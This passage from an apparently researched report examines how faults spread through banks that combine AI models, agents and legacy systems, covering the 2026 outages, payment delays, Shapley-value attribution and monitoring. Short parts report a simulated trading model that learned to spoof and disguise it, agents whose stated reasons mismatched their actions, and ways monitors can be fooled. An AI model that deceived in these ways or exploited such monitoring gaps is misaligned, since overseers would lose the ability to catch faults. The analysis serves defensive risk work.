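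| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug in a hardware system on the bank's own premises |
| 17 November | Apple | An internal update |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | Scheduled maintenance, which a senior official linked to a security patch |

The White House's *No Indication of a Cyberattack* (2026) reported no sign of a coordinated attack, state-sponsored activity or any malign actor. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the outages completely unrelated. Microsoft ruled out AI and AI agents as a cause of its own outage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026). Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin had earlier suggested on television that AI may have caused the grounding of flights, but he gave Congress a different account (Matishak, *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for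 tech*, 2026).

JPMorgan's outage is the most relevant to banks. Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage* reports that an FBI official traced it to software the bank had released that morning. Transactions were posting normally by the evening. Customers of other banks had trouble too, but *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays* (Bussewitz and Sweet, 2026) quotes the bank's spokesman as saying that other banks were affected only in transactions with Chase. The payment network Zelle kept running. The fault delayed payments between banks, but there is no sign that it damaged anyone else's systems.

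In the FAA outage, an old system failed because something new and fast was connected to it. The replacement work flooded the network with data and overwhelmed an older system, according to ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities*. A slow component contains a fault only if the components upstream wait for it. Otherwise, it may fail. A bank could run into this if it let agents send thousands of balance requests a minute to a core designed for a few hundred clerks. The core could stop responding even if every request were legitimate.

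AI may have contributed to outages indirectly, by finding software flaws faster than organisations can safely fix them. Microsoft's November security release dealt with 1,235 vulnerabilities, compared with 63 a year earlier, according to Observer's *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (2026). If each fix had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking something, the chance of at least one breakage would be about 6% with 63 fixes and 71% with 1,235. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, and no organisation needs every fix, but the calculation shows how outages could become common even if each patch were as reliable as before.

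The evidence for this link is strongest for the NSA. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed that outage to patching after a security alert about the programming language PHP, and AI had recently helped to find the flaws behind the alert. The evidence is weaker for Microsoft, which had started deploying its network fix in the summer and didn't specify what the fix was for. It is weakest for the FAA, which was replacing cables.

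Accounts of the JPMorgan outage conflict. The bank publicly blamed a bug and did not mention a security patch. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the outage as a side effect of patching and compared it to a sore arm after a vaccine (Phillips (2026), in *Bessent Downplays Bank Outage Fears*). Slashdot's *Bank CEOs, NSA Tell Congress That AI-Driven Patches Are Behind Outages* (2026) relays a newspaper report, based on three unnamed sources, that Wall Street executives told members of Congress much the same. The OCC called the outage an isolated incident but still planned a thorough investigation, according to TechCentral.ie's *AI speeds up the detection of software bugs* (2026). AI's role in this outage, the only one on the list at a bank, remains an open question until the OCC publishes something. Vasant Dhar, a professor of data science at New York University, told ABC News that nobody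 had fully explained any of the outages.

### How delays can act as a brake

Many of a bank's old routines delay transactions. Payments that miss a cut-off time go out the next working day, an overnight batch holds the day's instructions until evening, and a large transfer may need a second signature. Banks often adopted these routines because their computers or paperwork could not go any faster, but the delay also lets anyone who notices a mistake stop it before it takes effect.

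In an invented example, a bank sends £10 million of payments an hour from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. A fault duplicates 1% of them by value, so £100,000 an hour goes out twice. The table shows how much duplicated money has left the bank by the time staff notice the fault and stop all payments.

| When staff notice | Instant payments | Each payment waits two hours | One batch at 6 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 a.m. | £100,000 | £0 | £0 |
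| 2 p.m. | £500,000 | £300,000 | £0 |
| 9 a.m. the next day | £800,000 | £800,000 | £800,000 |

While the fault is running, the loss is r × (D − H), where r is the amount duplicated per hour, D is the time staff take to notice and H is the time each payment waits. If staff notice before the first payment leaves, the loss is zero. The delay prevents much of the loss if staff notice quickly, but none of it if they notice late. But a two-hour wait also keeps about £20 million of genuine payments in the queue for most of the day.

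Knight's case shows that a delay can easily be useless. Its system sent staff 97 automated emails about the error in the hour and a half before the market opened, and nobody acted on them. A slow step also gives a firm no protection unless the firm has the right to withdraw before the step is complete. US share trades took three business days to settle at the time, but Knight could not cancel its trades during those days, because a trade binds both sides as soon as it takes place and settlement only completes the exchange of shares and money.

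Manual approval is also limited by volume, so it is most useful for the few decisions that lead to many automatic ones. Knight's router made about 1,500 trades a second, and no group of people could have approved each one. But a person could have reviewed the release of the new code to the eight servers, and the SEC concluded that a simple second check might have averted the incident.

Batches can also make a fault worse. If an overnight job uses the wrong interest rate, it may apply the mistake to ten million accounts before staff arrive in the morning. A system that updated accounts one at a time during the day would make the same mistake, but staff could stop it after the first complaints. Overnight batches therefore limit the damage from faults that someone notices before the run, but they multiply faults that start during it.

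Slow processes can also hide a fault. On any one day, the porter's bank had only a few extra uploads and perhaps one extra refusal. An outage draws attention because it hurts many people at once, but a slow fault may never cause enough trouble in one day for anyone to investigate, even if it does more harm over a year.

### What happens when the delays go

No published study seems to compare a bank's losses before and after it removed an overnight batch or an approval step. The nearest evidence is about a different delay, the time engineers spend testing updates. In TechRadar's *Yes, it's been the worst week of major outages for 13 years* (2026), Gunter Ollmann of the security company Cobalt says that only a few months earlier, teams would have tested updates for longer and introduced them gradually. He thinks this is now too risky, because attackers use the same AI tools to find flaws.

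This weakly supports the idea that removing a delay increases harm. It is one expert's opinion about the whole industry, and nobody has shown that a longer test would have prevented any particular outage. An analysis that TechRadar cites found the worst run of outages since August 2013, so there was a comparable run long before AI was finding many flaws.

Waiting can also be the more dangerous choice. According to Observer, a quick fix may break a system, while a slow one leaves a known flaw open, and attackers may exploit some flaws within days. A bank cannot tell in advance whether it is patching too quickly or too slowly. An old core system makes the choice harder because it takes longer to test and a patch may disturb unrecorded connections.

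The FCA's small sample of firms with frequent releases suggested that speed does not always lead to more failures. Faster systems, such as Zions' new core, can also repair damage sooner. The danger seems to come from speeding up actions without speeding up the checks on them. At Knight, which could trade in fractions of a second, staff took 45 minutes to stop the router.

AI agents could remove some of the unplanned delays that slow bank runs. At present, a bank gains time because many customers don't follow the news or don't get round to moving their money. Phillips quotes Michael Barr, a member of the Federal Reserve's board, who warned in November 2026 that customers' agents might notice a better interest rate or a sign of trouble and move deposits immediately. A bank run could then unfold in minutes, and a bank that had relied on slow customers would have no way to restore the delay.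 Barr's warning is a forecast, and agents that spread deposits among several banks in advance could make some runs less severe.

When a bank replaces old systems, it can build delays back in. It could settle most small payments immediately and hold large or unusual ones for a few hours, with a clear right to cancel them. The delay would then depend on how hard each action is to undo, whereas the old batch treated a £20 gas bill and a £2 million transfer the same. To set the length of the delay, the bank would first need to know how quickly its staff usually notice a fault.

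## Does explaining each model explain the system?

After a fault spreads, the bank has to find where it started. Many banks already use software that explains the output of a single model, so an obvious approach is to explain each model in turn and combine the explanations. This works well for simple chains of models, but much less well for the loops, fixed rules and agents that surround the models in a bank with old infrastructure.

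### Dividing a score among its inputs

An attribution explains a model's output by dividing it among the inputs. It needs a baseline, such as a typical applicant, because it explains why one applicant's output differs from the baseline's. Attributions usually divide the output using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing credit among the members of a team. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements, reports that SHAP, which applies this rule to models, is among the most widely used explanation methods at UK financial firms.

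Suppose a credit model gives a baseline applicant a risk score of 10. Irregular pay alone would raise the score to 14, large existing debts alone would raise it to 20, and both together would raise it to 40. Together the two inputs add 30 points, but how many of those points we attribute to each depends on which input we change first.

| Order | Irregular pay adds | Existing debts add |
|---|---|---|
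| Pay first | 4 | 26 |
| Debts first | 20 | 10 |
| Average | 12 | 18 |

The Shapley value is the average over every possible order, so irregular pay gets 12 points and existing debts get 18. For m inputs, the value for input i is

φᵢ = (1/m!) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all m! orders, and S is the set of inputs that come before i in each order. The term v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the baseline's. The shares always add up to the difference between the applicant's output and the baseline's, a property called efficiency. With 22 inputs there are about 4.2 million combinations, so most software either samples them or uses shortcuts that suit one type of model.

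The choice of baseline can greatly change the explanation. In *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) explained a model's prediction of an older man's risk of death. Age and sex dominated the explanation when they compared him with the general population, but when they compared him with other older men, sex no longer contributed and physical activity mattered much more. Similarly, if a bank compared the hospital porter only with other people on irregular pay, the porter's existing debts would matter more in the explanation.

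### Passing credit back through a chain

If a bank's model uses an outside credit score, an ordinary attribution shows only how much the score mattered. Chen and colleagues extend the attribution to the inputs behind the score by working backwards from the final result.

Let Δ be the gap between the applicant's score and the baseline's. Let A be the amount of the final result that the bank's model attributes to that score, and let aⱼ be the part of the gap that the upstream model attributes to its own input j. The input's share of the final result is then

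aⱼ × A/Δ

The ratio A/Δ is the effect of each point of the score on the final result. Multiplying an input's contribution to the score by this ratio gives the input's share of the final result. If an input feeds two scores, its two shares are added together. The same step can be repeated through any number of models.

In an invented example, a bank calculates an applicant's risk score as 0.6 × fraud score + 0.4 × credit score, and a higher value of any of the three scores means more risk. The applicant's fraud score is 0.5 above the baseline because a new device adds 0.4 and an address mismatch adds 0.1. The credit score is 0.2 below the baseline because the address adds 0.1 and a good repayment history subtracts 0.3.

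| Original input | Through the fraud score | Through the credit score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New device | +0.24 | | +0.24 |
| Address mismatch | +0.06 | +0.04 | +0.10 |
| Repayment history | | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| What the bank's own model shows | +0.30 | −0.08 | +0.22 |

The bank would correctly conclude from its own model that the fraud score hurt this applicant and the credit score helped, but it would miss that the address mismatch did harm through both. If the mismatch came from an old system that drops flat numbers, correcting it would lower the applicant's risk score by 0.10, nearly half of the total increase, but the bank could not learn this from either score alone.

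The three firms could produce this table without showing one another their models. The bank would send +0.30 to the fraud-screening firm and −0.08 to the credit agency. Each firm would split its figure among its own inputs and send the result back. Some information would still leak. The agency knows its score was 0.2 below the baseline, so it could divide −0.08 by −0.2 and learn that the bank gives credit scores a weight of 0.4. The agency would learn less if the bank's model were more complicated.

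All the firms must also use the same baseline. Suppose the credit agency measured from its own average customer, who is riskier, so that the applicant was 0.4 below the baseline instead of 0.2. If the address still added 0.1 and repayment history now subtracted 0.5, the address would get 0.02 through the credit score, and its total would fall from 0.10 to 0.08. Every column would still add up, so nobody would have reason to suspect a mistake.

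### The test on a simulated bank

Chen and colleagues tested their method on data from homeowners who had applied for credit secured on their homes. They divided 22 inputs among three models. A "fraud" model and a "credit" model each produced a score, and a "bank" model combined these scores with the remaining inputs to predict repayment. They explained the results for 1,000 applicants, using 100 applicants as the baseline.

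They compared the method with three others that treat the whole chain as a black box and therefore need access to every model. They judged each explanation by replacing the five inputs it ranked highest and measuring how much the prediction changed. Their method did about as well as the best two alternatives, KernelSHAP and IME, and was several orders of magnitude faster. It did much better than the third, LIME, and was about ten times as fast.

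This is the best evidence that explanations can be combined across a bank's models, but the test was fairly easy. Each input went to only one model, so a case like the address could not arise. The "fraud" model had learned to predict repayment rather than fraud. The final model's area under the curve was 0.681, so it would rank a good risk above a bad one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An explanation can describe such a model faithfully without identifying what makes people repay.

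The method can also explain a model's errors, which may be more useful for finding faults between systems. Chen and colleagues took a model that predicts deaths and converted weights from kilograms to pounds in part of the test data, as middleware might. Attributing the model's error to its inputs exposed the change among people who had died, but not clearly among survivors.

The joined figures are exact when every model in the chain is linear, as in the address example, and approximate otherwise. Chen and colleagues suggest using the method mainly for debugging and finding leads to investigate. For high-stakes decisions, they think exact methods or simpler models may be more appropriate, although neither may be possible when several companies keep their models secret.

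### Where joining breaks down

The joined method can give absurd results when a fixed rule has a threshold. Suppose a rule approves anyone with a risk score below 0.50, and the baseline applicant fails with 0.505. Another applicant has an address mismatch that adds 0.10 and a repayment history that subtracts 0.11, so the score is 0.495 and the applicant passes. Exact Shapley values give repayment history all the credit, because it secures approval with or without the mismatch. The joined method divides the change in outcome, 1, by the change in score, −0.01. It therefore gives the address mismatch −10 and repayment history +11, which correctly add up to 1 but are meaningless separately. Averaging over 100 baselines would reduce the effect of one such case, but banks use cut-offs everywhere, and many applicants are close to one.

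The method can miss effects that cancel exactly. In the address example, if repayment history lowered the credit score by only 0.1, the score would match the baseline and Δ would be zero. The method treats division by zero as zero, so the address would get 0.06 instead of 0.10.

Loops are a more serious obstacle, because the method assumes that information passes through the models once and in order. The porter's fraud score rose from 35 to 65, and an attribution would correctly assign all 30 points to the three rounds of uploads. But it would not trace the uploads back to the agent's letters or the document model's low confidence, because the fraud model treats uploads as a fact about the applicant. To trace the score back that far, the bank would need to lay out the rounds in sequence and add an equation for how applicants respond to letters, because its software has none.

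Old systems also overwrite stored data. If a pricing model used last night's balance and tonight's batch job replaces it, the bank can no longer calculate the attribution unless it kept a copy. An outside supplier may have the necessary records but refuse to share them. Without the credit agency's help, the bank in the address example would find only the 0.06 that came through the fraud score.

### Explaining a decision and predicting a change

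A correct explanation of a past decision can be a poor guide to what would happen if something changed. For example, two applicants might each send three rounds of uploads and be declined because their fraud scores reached 60 or more. One score rises from 35 to 65 and the other from 45 to 75. Measured from the starting scores, Shapley values assign each round a third of the blame in both cases. But if the bank ignored one round, the first applicant's score would drop to 55 and they would get the loan, while the second applicant's score would drop to 65 and they would still be declined.

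Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this weakness is general. Their result covers methods, including SHAP, that divide the full difference from the baseline among the inputs and treat inputs separately when they do not interact. For flexible models such as neural networks, someone using these attributions cannot be sure of beating random guessing about whether raising an input would raise or lower the output.

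An input with zero attribution can still affect a model's output. In a model with one input, the attribution is the applicant's output minus the baseline's. Suppose the model gives a 5% default risk both to an applicant who uses 40% of a credit limit and to a baseline applicant who uses 10%. The attribution is zero, but the risk could still jump to 9% when the applicant's usage reaches 45%.

The theorem concerns the worst case and does not apply to linear models. But Bilodeau and colleagues found that the methods could fail on average too, in theory and in tests on eight standard datasets. They recommend deciding exactly which question to ask, then running the model many times with different inputs. The porter's bank could easily run the fraud model with zero, one, two and three rounds of uploads.

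That would show how the fraud model responds, but not how the whole bank would. If the bank changed the model, the agent might send different letters, applicants might react differently, and other teams might retrain their own models. At the second bank, the income and spending errors cancelled out, and an attribution would not have shown that correcting one of them would lead to wrong refusals.

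### Explaining what a group of agents did

Some researchers divide the credit for a system's output among its components or agents instead of its inputs. Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, object that dividing credit with Shapley values requires a result for every subset of components, and most subsets of an agent system cannot work. If a loan decision needs a document reader, an agent and a rule, and fails without any one of them, each gets one-third of the credit, however well or badly it did its job.

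Removing an agent also changes what the later agents read, so every rerun is a different conversation. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) avoids this by working from a single recorded run. A language model traces each part of the final answer back to the statements it depends on, and the agents that made those statements share the credit. If one agent finds the key evidence and another writes the answer directly from it, each gets half the credit. A third agent that reworded the evidence gets none if its version wasn't used.

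In a medical workflow with three agents, this method took 85.7% fewer model calls than testing every subset, because it needed one run instead of seven. The two methods ranked the agents similarly, with a correlation of 0.81. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that there is no single correct way to draw the links. They also found that an agent could contribute little to the answer and still do a lot of damage when it failed. A bank that used such shares to decide which agents to check could easily overlook one like the porter's, which only writes letters.

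Other researchers start from a failed run and look for the mistake that caused it. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that identifying the exact step was much harder than identifying the agent with every method it compared. Guo, Long and Zhang (2026), in *BLADE*, describe a run in which a program correctly found the two US presidents' birthplaces that are farthest apart, the next agent misread one of them, and later agents repeated the error. The run's dependency graph links all these steps, but it does not distinguish the agent that made the mistake from the ones that passed it on.

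Guo and colleagues tested eight approaches on 1,228 failed runs. Using information about which steps depended on which gave mixed results. Also checking how each agent had used what it received raised accuracy in finding the faulty step by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points on all four sets of runs they tried it on. On three of those sets, checking only the most likely links worked at least as well as checking all of them. These gains are modest, but they suggest that a bank investigating a chain of agents should focus on a few important handoffs and compare what went in with what came out.

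*From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compared attribution with reading the record of an agent's run. Attributions for a simple classifier of job advertisements stayed fairly stable under slight changes to the data. A language model then checked agents' records on 50 airline customer-service tasks against six criteria. Agents had lost track of the state of the task in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. SHAP, an attribution method, could rank the six criteria by overall importance but could not locate the fault in a particular run.

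That comparison put SHAP at a slight disadvantage, because its input was only six yes-or-no labels per run, with no information about individual steps. The pattern did not appear in a second set of tasks, where agents succeeded in only 2 of 33 attempts. Losing track of state is a plausible cause of failure, but a hard task might cause both.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that reading a finished record cannot establish what caused an agent's failure. In one collection of safety tests, replies from online services carried about 85% of the successful attacks. But about 85% of the test tasks used that route, so the figure does not show that the route is more dangerous. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want researchers to return to a saved point in the run, change only the suspected cause, and let the agent continue.

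A system restored from a saved state may not reproduce the original run if the save is incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated system whose tools sometimes failed at random. Restored copies always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The saved files left out the system's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original.

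That experiment used no language models, and the final results were the same despite the differences along the way, but it shows that copies can agree perfectly and all be wrong. In a bank with old infrastructure, there are many more things a copy could leave out, such as a counter in the core's code or the order in which last night's jobs ran. Before relying on a rerun to explain a failure, the bank should check that an unchanged rerun reproduces what happened.

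Asking the agent for its reasons is much easier, but the answer may be wrong. In *TriEx*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents playing strategy games with hidden information. They found systematic mismatches between what the agents said, what they believed about their opponents and what they did. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also warn that a language model can write convincing reasoning that does not reflect how it reached its conclusion.

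Such reasons can also leave out what matters. If the porter's agent explained that it had requested more payslips to verify income, the explanation would match its instructions but omit the fraud score, because the agent has no information about what happens to the uploads.

### What people in a bank need explained

People in different parts of a bank ask for different explanations. Evite and colleagues divide AI in a financial institution into four layers, each with its own demands for explanation. The table applies these demands to the porter.

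| Layer | Main demand at that layer | What it would mean for the porter |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Accuracy, and reasons for a score | Three rounds of uploads added 30 points |
| Decision-support tool | A reason that staff can understand and use | "Unusual number of documents" |
| Enterprise architecture | Explanations that are fast and cheap enough | The bank can produce a reason before it sends the decision |
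| Laws, markets and people | Fairness, and a way to contest the decision | Somebody reviews the refusal |

A bank could meet all four demands without anyone learning why the porter had sent so many documents. The connection between the agent and the fraud model is part of the enterprise architecture, but the demands at that level are mainly about speed and cost. Both do limit explanations in practice. One interviewee could leave explanations to run overnight, while another said that finding the smallest change that would reverse a decision required a search that took a lot of computation on a large model.

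The interviewees generally treated accuracy and compliance as preconditions and thought ease of understanding determined whether staff would adopt a system. Some were using language models to turn Shapley values into plain English. That makes the reasons easier to read, but adds another model that can get them wrong. One interviewee warned that such an explanation might have little to do with the actual input, and stressed that it needed constant manual checks.

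### What supervisors expect

Supervisors generally expect firms to be able to explain the AI they use for important decisions. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed model-risk guidelines from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the US. Only a couple of the guidelines mentioned explainability explicitly, but many implied it, for instance by requiring validators to assess whether a model is conceptually sound. The review predates SR 26-2, so the US guidance it covers includes SR 11-7.

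The strictest rule Pérez-Cruz and colleagues found was in the United Arab Emirates, where a firm must not treat a third-party model as fit for purpose unless the firm fully understands it. Many UK firms could struggle to meet that standard. About half of those in the Bank of England's 2024 survey only partly understood the AI they used, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues attribute to third-party models. They also note that, under the guidelines, a model that is hard to explain tends to get a higher risk rating, which makes explanation more important for the very models that lack it.

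Attributions may not satisfy these requirements anyway. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that an explanation may misrepresent the model, change sharply after a small change in the data, or fail to hold for a wider population. There is also no agreed way to check whether an explanation is correct, and a false one can look plausible. These problems affect even a single model, and combining explanations of several models can only add to them.

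They therefore suggest that supervisors sometimes accept less explanation in return for better performance. A bank could use a complex model that falls somewhat short of the explainability standard if it clearly and significantly outperformed simpler ones. The bank would test the model's stability often, monitor its outputs and keep people involved. It would also install circuit breakers, which automatically halt activity when a measure crosses a set limit. For models that help set a bank's capital requirements, supervisors could allow this only for certain types of risk, or limit how far the model could reduce the requirements.

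Refusing all such models would mean losing some benefits. One of Evite and colleagues' interviewees described a credit model at a bank in Asia that used unconventional data and helped increase the number of credit-card customers by 40%. This is one person's account, and growth in customers does not prove that the loans were good, but some of those people might otherwise have had no access to credit.

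The argument for testing outcomes is even stronger for a whole system, because nobody can fully explain one. But the tests have to cover the system's final decisions. The fraud model in the porter's case would pass a test of its own performance, but a test of final decisions among people with irregular pay would reveal the jump in refusals, even if nobody could explain a single score.

A bank still needs explanations to decide which groups to test and what to repair. Customers need them too, and European data-protection law gives people the right to contest some automated decisions. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest telling customers what would have changed the result, for example that a mortgage would have been approved if their debts had been 15% lower. The porter would be told, "You would have got the loan if you had sent us fewer of the documents we asked for." This would not help the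 porter, but anyone at the bank who read it would know that something was wrong.

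## Can monitoring catch a system-wide fault in time?

An explanation helps only once somebody has picked out a decision to explain. Monitoring should find trouble while it is happening, but most monitoring covers only one model at a time. A model's owner tracks whether the inputs have changed, the scores have shifted and the predictions are still accurate, and gets an alarm when any of these measures leaves its normal range.

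### Every model within its limits

At the hospital porter's bank, the new document model leads to 30 extra refusals a month, all among the 60 applicants with irregular pay. Suppose those 60 people send about 150 extra rounds of papers between them, and each round adds ten points to a fraud score. That makes 1,500 points spread over 1,000 applicants, so the average fraud score rises by only 1.5. With invented limits, the bank's figures might look like this:

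| Component and measure | Before | After | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document model: average error in income | 3.1% | 2.8% | Above 5% |
| Document model: applications with low confidence | 2% | 7% | Above 10% |
| Agent: letters a month | 400 | 550 | Above 600 |
| Fraud model: average score | 28 | 29.5 | Above 31 |
| Affordability rule: applications that pass | 88% | 88% | Below 85% |
| Pricing model: average interest rate | 11.20% | 11.25% | Above 11.50% |
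| Whole process: applications approved | 80% | 77% | None |

No owner gets an alarm, and the document model's accuracy has improved. An alarm on the number of approvals would help, but perhaps not straight away. Chance alone typically moves the monthly number by about 13, so a bank might set the alarm at three times that, or 38 below the usual 800. One month with 770 approvals would not trigger it, but two such months together would, because the combined shortfall of 60 is more than three times the typical two-month chance variation of 18. This assumes that the normal approval rate stays at 80%, but in practice it also changes with the economy and the bank's advertising.

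Monitoring can also miss a gradual fault if the baseline moves with it. Suppose a bank compares each month's approval rate with the previous month's and sets an alarm for a three-point drop. If the rate fell by one percentage point a month, the alarm would never go off, although approvals would fall from 80% to 68% in a year. Comparing every month with a fixed period avoids this, but someone then has to decide when the applicants have changed enough to justify a new baseline.

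### Following one case through every component

To see the whole process, the bank needs to use one identifier for each application at every step. The porter's case number would appear in every message between components, on each letter and on the page where the porter uploads payslips. When the payslips arrive, the software can then record that the bank asked for them, so the record includes the step that passes through the applicant.

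Tracing a case through an old core banking system is awkward. The system's overnight files may have a fixed layout with no room for a case number. Engineers would then have to keep a separate table that matches each case number to the core system's own references. If that table contains an error, the trace can link one customer's balance to another customer's application.

Each component also has to store what it received, what it produced and when, and which version of the model, rule or prompt it used. This includes any balance that the next batch job will overwrite. A workshop of the Artificial Intelligence Consortium proposed four steps for AI systems whose outputs no longer match expectations: identify the type of failure, detect it from observable signals, collect the minimum evidence needed to diagnose it, and apply controls chosen in advance. In the porter's case, the minimum evidence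 might be the date of the new document model, the three letters and the fraud score after each upload. The bank would have to be storing this small amount of data before anyone knew it was important.

The records become much more useful when the bank adds each case's final outcome, such as a refusal, an interest rate or a decision that staff later reversed. The bank can then group outcomes by the route each case took. At the porter's bank, this would show that applicants with three rounds of uploads had suddenly become common after a release and that most were refused, even if nobody had suspected a problem with irregular pay. However, a large bank has thousands of possible routes, and a few will look bad by chance.

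A dependency graph can make alarms more sensitive by showing the bank which measures to combine. Suppose the share of low-confidence applications, the number of letters and the average fraud score are each 1.8 standard deviations above normal, so none reaches the alarm limit of 3. If the three measures normally vary independently, their combined deviation is 3 × 1.8/√3, or about 3.1, which is enough for an alarm. But measures from linked components tend to move together even in ordinary weeks. If each pair has a correlation of 0.5, the combined deviation is only 2.2, which is below the limit.

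Checking only the pairs of models that are connected in the graph also reduces false alarms. With a limit of three times the usual variation, a measure that follows a bell curve gives a false alarm about 0.27% of the time. A bank with 39 models that checked all 741 pairs every day would get about two false alarms a day. If only 60 pairs were connected, checking just those would produce roughly one a week.

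Finally, the bank can replay known cases through the live systems. It might send 50 made-up applications every night and compare the decisions with agreed answers, which could catch changes that nobody announces, such as a supplier's update, and that tests before a release miss. The bank would need to mark these cases so that no loan reached the ledger, and outside agencies would have to hold matching test records. A nightly replay could expose a misread decimal point or a shift in credit scores like Equifax's within a day. Like a test before release, it would expose the porter's problem only if some of the made-up applicants answered letters.

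### Monitors from the model to the market

Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025), in *The Agentic Regulator*, propose a much larger monitoring system for AI in finance. They argue that generative AI and agents change too often for one validation and occasional reviews. Their alternative is a set of "regulatory blocks", which can be anything from fixed rules to AI agents. A firm could replace a block when a law changed without altering the model beside it. The blocks form four layers:

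| Layer | Who runs it | What it collects | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beside each model | The firm | Inputs, outputs, performance and signs of attack | Slow or isolate the model within milliseconds, and record each intervention in a log that nobody can alter |
| Across the firm | The firm | Measurements from the model-level blocks, combined with business data such as customer groups and trading limits | Find failures that occur together, trigger circuit breakers and send new limits to the models |
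| Across the sector | Regulators | Anonymised measurements from many firms, and market data | Look for collusion or shared weaknesses, and issue compulsory changes to controls |
| Audit | Independent auditors | Logs and combined measurements | Give outside assurance |

At the porter's bank, the blocks beside each model would probably detect nothing, just like the owners' own alarms. The firm-wide layer has a better chance because it can compare groups of customers. But the proposal deals with models and agents, and a bank with old infrastructure would also need measurements from its middleware, its overnight jobs and the affordability rule in the core system's code.

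Sector-wide monitoring could detect faults too small for any one bank to notice. Suppose ten banks each receive 60 applications a month from people with irregular pay, and a fault in a shared credit score raises refusals in this group from 12 to 17 at each bank. That number often varies by three by chance, so no bank has much reason to investigate. Across all ten, refusals rise from 120 to 170, which is about five times the typical chance variation. But the banks would have to define irregular pay in the same way, and anonymised data may not be detailed enough. Members of the Artificial Intelligence Consortium suggested the more modest steps of standard AI incident reports and voluntary reporting of systems' outputs.

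The evidence for the layered system is thin. Kurshan and colleagues report neither a working version nor a test of one. They illustrate it with spoofing, in which a trader tries to move the price by placing orders they don't intend to complete. In other researchers' market simulation, a model that generated orders learned to spoof and to disguise this as legitimate trading. Adding a second model that tried to detect spoofing eventually made the first model stop. In another simulation, a trading program that learned by trial and error discovered spoofing when its only goal was profit. Byrd's earlier work reduced such behaviour by changing how the program trained.

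These results support placing a detector beside a trading model. They do not test whether four layers can exchange information quickly enough, or whether the firm-wide layer would recognise a new problem. Byrd used known spoofing strategies for training, but nobody at the porter's bank could have supplied examples of its fault in advance.

The regulators' power to change controls also exposes all the banks to the same regulatory mistakes. If a regulator sent every bank a faulty limit at once, the monitoring system itself would cause a common shock. Releasing changes to a few banks first would reduce that danger but would leave the others unprotected for longer.

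### Monitors with the same blind spot

A monitor can share the faults of the system it watches. If both use the same language model, for example, both may misread the same document. Kurshan and colleagues recommend monitors with different designs and suppliers, and spare monitors that check one another's results.

Extra monitors, like extra forecasting models, add little when their errors are correlated. By Nagaraj and Lee's formula, averaging five independent monitors cuts the variance of the error by 80%. If the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.6, five monitors cut it by only 32%, and even a thousand could not cut it by more than 40%. In their example, five monitors read the same log, so one forged log misleads them all. At a bank, monitors from five different suppliers would still share an error if they all read incomes after the middleware had turned blanks into zeros.

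Adding monitors can be useless if none of them measures what has changed. Nagaraj and Lee describe a programming agent whose monitors count destructive operations but do not record what the operations affect. If the agent makes the same number of deletions but moves them from a test copy to the main system, the count stays the same. The fraud team has a similar problem because its data do not distinguish uploads the bank requested from those it did not. An honest applicant who answered three letters looks the same as a forger who tried three times. A field recording whether the bank requested each upload would help more than additional monitors.

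Controls can also hide evidence of a fault. If the bank limited the agent to two letters per application, the letter count would look normal while the agent kept trying to send a third. Nagaraj and Lee therefore want monitors to record what an agent attempts as well as what the controls allow. This is fairly easy when attempts pass through a gateway, but harder when an agent types into an old terminal, where the software may record only completed entries.

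To guard against monitors that an attacker has taken over, a bank could use the median of the monitors' readings instead of the average, because a few false values cannot move the median far. With normally distributed errors and a large group of monitors, the median's variance is about 57% higher than the average's, so the bank would need about 57% more monitors for the same precision. The median does not help if most of the monitors are wrong in the same way.

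### Two estimates of the same risk

A bank may be able to detect a missing connection without knowing where it is. Nagaraj and Lee propose estimating the risk from a group of agents in two ways and investigating any lasting gap between the results.

One estimate starts from the architecture. For each agent and each kind of reversible harm, the bank calculates

mismatch = (exposure weight × reach) − (control weight × containment)

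Reach is the harm the agent could do if fully active, and containment is the harm its controls could prevent or reverse. The mismatch is weighted reach minus weighted containment, and the weights depend on conditions. In the paper's example, reach is 1 and containment is 1.5. In calm conditions the weights are 0.3 and 1, so the mismatch is 0.3 − 1.5 = −1.2 and the controls are more than sufficient. Under stress, agents use more of their powers and the people who review them fall behind. The weights become 2.2 and 0.4, so the mismatch rises to 2.2 − 0.6 = +1.6, although the architecture is the same. The bank then averages the mismatch over the worst conditions.

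The other estimate comes from a statistical formula that the bank fits to past incidents, without considering the architecture. The formula predicts risk from observable indicators, such as how common attacks are, how many agents share a model, how many steps they take between human checks and how long ago they were last validated. Nagaraj and Lee compare this pairing of estimates to bank stress tests, in which supervisors use a simple model of the whole bank to check detailed calculations.

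If R is the risk and x stands for the indicators, the variation in R has two parts:

Var(R) = Var(E[R | x]) + E[Var(R | x)]

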